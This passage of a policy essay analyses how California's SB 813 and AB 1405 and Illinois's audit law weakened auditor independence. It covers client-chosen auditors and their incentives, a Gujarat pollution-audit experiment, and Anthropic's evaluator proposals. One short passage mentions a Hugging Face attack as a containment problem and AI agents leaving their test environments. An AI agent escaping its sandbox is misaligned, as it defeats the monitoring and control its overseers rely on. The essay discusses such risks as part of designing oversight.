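By late August the commission had been dropped, along with its seats for accountants, workers and civil society. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, and the state's technology department had complained that the commission's work would overlap with California's existing frontier law. The cost and the overlap are enough to explain its removal without any lobbying.

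Two later changes are harder to explain. On 24 August the bill still defined an AI audit as a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Two days later, it defined an audit as a check of "internal controls, processes, or systems". The 24 August version also barred a designated expert from any financial dependence on the company it assessed. The 26 August version dropped the word "financial" and allowed the company to pay the expert at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

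A strict ban on financial dependence might have left nobody to pay for assessments, because the state had not offered to. That is a good reason to allow payment, but the change also helped organisations that wanted to sell assessments and developers that wanted to choose their assessors. None of the published letters contains a request for this wording, so the public record does not show who asked for it.

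The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an independent verification organisation as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits internal controls. But the state must choose these organisations for their ability to assess the risks of the model itself, and under a separate clause they need not audit compliance with state law.

AB 1405 was softened in a similar way. In 2025 the bill would have barred auditors from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final version bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the client only during the audit. It also bans any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Because few people understand frontier models and many of them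 have worked for a developer, a strict rule could have excluded many of the people able to do the audits. But auditors who hope to work for a client later have a reason to be lenient with it.

Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of AB 1405's reporting and independence rules because their own board already regulates them. The exemption spares them duplicate paperwork and gives them an advantage over small research groups that have to meet the new rules from scratch.

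### Who supported the audits

California's legislators had tried to require audits before. The Assembly committee found that earlier versions of four bills, including SB 53, required outside audits, but the final versions did not. New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement, according to MultiState.

The trade associations objected that auditors lacked standards, credentials and accountability. SB 813 would have started to supply these, but the California Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and BSA also opposed versions of it. They wanted international bodies to write the standards, because separate rules in each state would cost companies more. Their position is consistent, but it would delay audits until the international bodies finish, which benefits the companies.

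Supporters of SB 813 included Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms, as well as child safety groups, the Omidyar Network and several AI safety organisations. Anthropic also supported the final bill. The company distinguished between audits of controls and technical assessments of models, and said that designated experts could "check the homework" of developers. OpenAI is not on the list of positions on SB 813, though the Assembly committee reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported the Illinois bill.

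Anthropic's support matches what it has argued in public. In 2024 the company favoured outside testing but thought it was too early to set the standards. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders and for powers to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. He compared this system to aviation regulation.

The laws that Anthropic and OpenAI supported require much less than that. California requires no audit, and Illinois auditors mainly check whether a developer has followed its own framework and the Act's other duties. Both companies had already published frameworks, and an audit would take a smaller share of their revenue than of their smaller rivals' revenue. If an Illinois audit costs $5 million, that is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. Smaller developers are exempt, so the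 share would be largest for a company just above the threshold. This would make support cheap for the largest developers, but it does not show that cost was their motive.

### Auditors chosen by their clients

When a developer selects its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Suppose an audit earns the auditor a profit of $2 million a year, and a developer that receives a bad report has an even chance of taking the next five years' work elsewhere. A bad report then costs the auditor $5 million on average. Suppose also that if the auditor hides a problem and somebody discovers it, the damage to its reputation costs $40 million. The auditor then makes more money by hiding the problem unless the chance of discovery is higher than one in eight.

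SB 813's ban on payment tied to the result does little to stop a developer from pressuring its auditor, because the developer can pay this year's fee in full and hire another auditor next year. The pressure is worse in a market with few customers. An auditor with four clients of equal size loses a quarter of its income when one leaves.

A field experiment measured this effect in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) worked with the state regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system. The regulator's programme chose each of these plants' auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the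 second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

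Under the same reform for AI, a state would assign auditors to developers at random and collect the fees itself. An auditor would then lose no future work by giving an unfavourable report, so even a small risk of being caught in a false one would favour honesty. But random assignment needs several capable auditors, and there may be only a handful. A developer could also reasonably object to showing its most sensitive systems to an auditor it did not choose and whose security it could not check.

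### Anthropic's evaluator clauses

Anthropic's June 2026 framework suggested paying evaluators with government money or from a pooled fund to keep them financially independent of any one developer. It also proposed exploring a licensing system and called for evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer they evaluate.

The bill that leaked in October was weaker on these points. It required regular outside evaluation, but it let developers pay their evaluators directly and included no uniform licensing requirement. In the numerical example, a developer under these rules could still have an incentive to choose a lenient evaluator, and no licensing body would monitor its choice. After the criticism, the company promised to address the selection of lenient evaluators.

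One argument against licensing, similar to the one Anthropic made about emergency shutdowns, is that an administration that disliked a developer could license only evaluators hostile to that developer, or so few that they could charge what they liked. Existing evaluators might also ask for demanding entry rules to keep competitors out, as Stigler would have predicted. A register with published criteria, like the one California is planning, limits both risks, although somebody still has to enforce the criteria. The Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the 2025 version of the registry, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

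### Certification without a limit on risk

The experiment in Gujarat could detect dishonest auditors because the law limited pollution, and anyone with the right instrument could measure the pollution. AI laws give auditors no comparable limit, because they set thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe but no limit on its probability.

An Illinois auditor can certify that a developer has substantially complied with the Act and its own framework. The report must list material deviations and the reasons for them, assess internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer can get a better report by making vaguer promises. For example, if a developer promises to test its model's hacking skills every month and misses March, its report will list a deviation. A developer that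 promises to test "periodically" and does so twice a year will have no deviation to report, even though it tested less often.

The lack of a limit therefore favours checks of paperwork and the firms that sell them. Consultancies on the European standards committee also had a commercial interest in rules about process. The August change to SB 813 moved the Californian definition in the same direction.

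Checking developers' controls can still prevent harm. The Hugging Face attack was partly a containment problem. An auditor doesn't need to decide how much risk is acceptable to check who monitors agents and what happens when one leaves its test environment. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move beyond documents that developers write about themselves. That is an improvement even if auditors check only whether those documents are true.

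Evaluators could also do more without a legal limit on risk. Under Anthropic's June framework, the evaluator would publish whether it disagreed with the developer's risk estimate. If a developer put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the evaluator put it at 1 in 500, the public would learn of a twentyfold disagreement. Legislators would still have to decide whether either chance was acceptable, but they would have a better basis for the decision. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks would also help, because a developer could not pass an audit simply by promising very little.

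### Bringing auditors in early

Auditors have a good case for taking part before the rules are final. They know which records developers keep, which claims nobody can check, and how long an evaluation takes. If a legislature waits to consult them until the standards are complete, developers will have supplied most of the technical advice, and the standards may be easy to follow but hard to verify. Early work also trains auditors, who can't become competent without access to models. Anthropic made a similar point in 2024, arguing that the way to learn what worked was to try out a testing system and collect evidence.

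The first auditors may describe their own methods as the standard. Fathom's role in SB 813 shows the risk, since the bill it sponsored would originally have made it one of the few eligible certifiers and given its certificates legal force. A legislature can use such a group's expertise without giving it that advantage by publishing the group's proposals, asking rival auditors to comment, and requiring evaluators to show that they can find faults planted in a test system.

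The June version of SB 813 would have allowed voluntary pilot programmes to test whether the standards worked. The final law omits them and requires working groups that include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors" and AI safety experts. Rival engineers may notice when a standard favours one company, but they share an interest in keeping audits cheap. The agency must consult auditors, consumer groups and unions "as appropriate", but it does not have to include any of them in the working groups.
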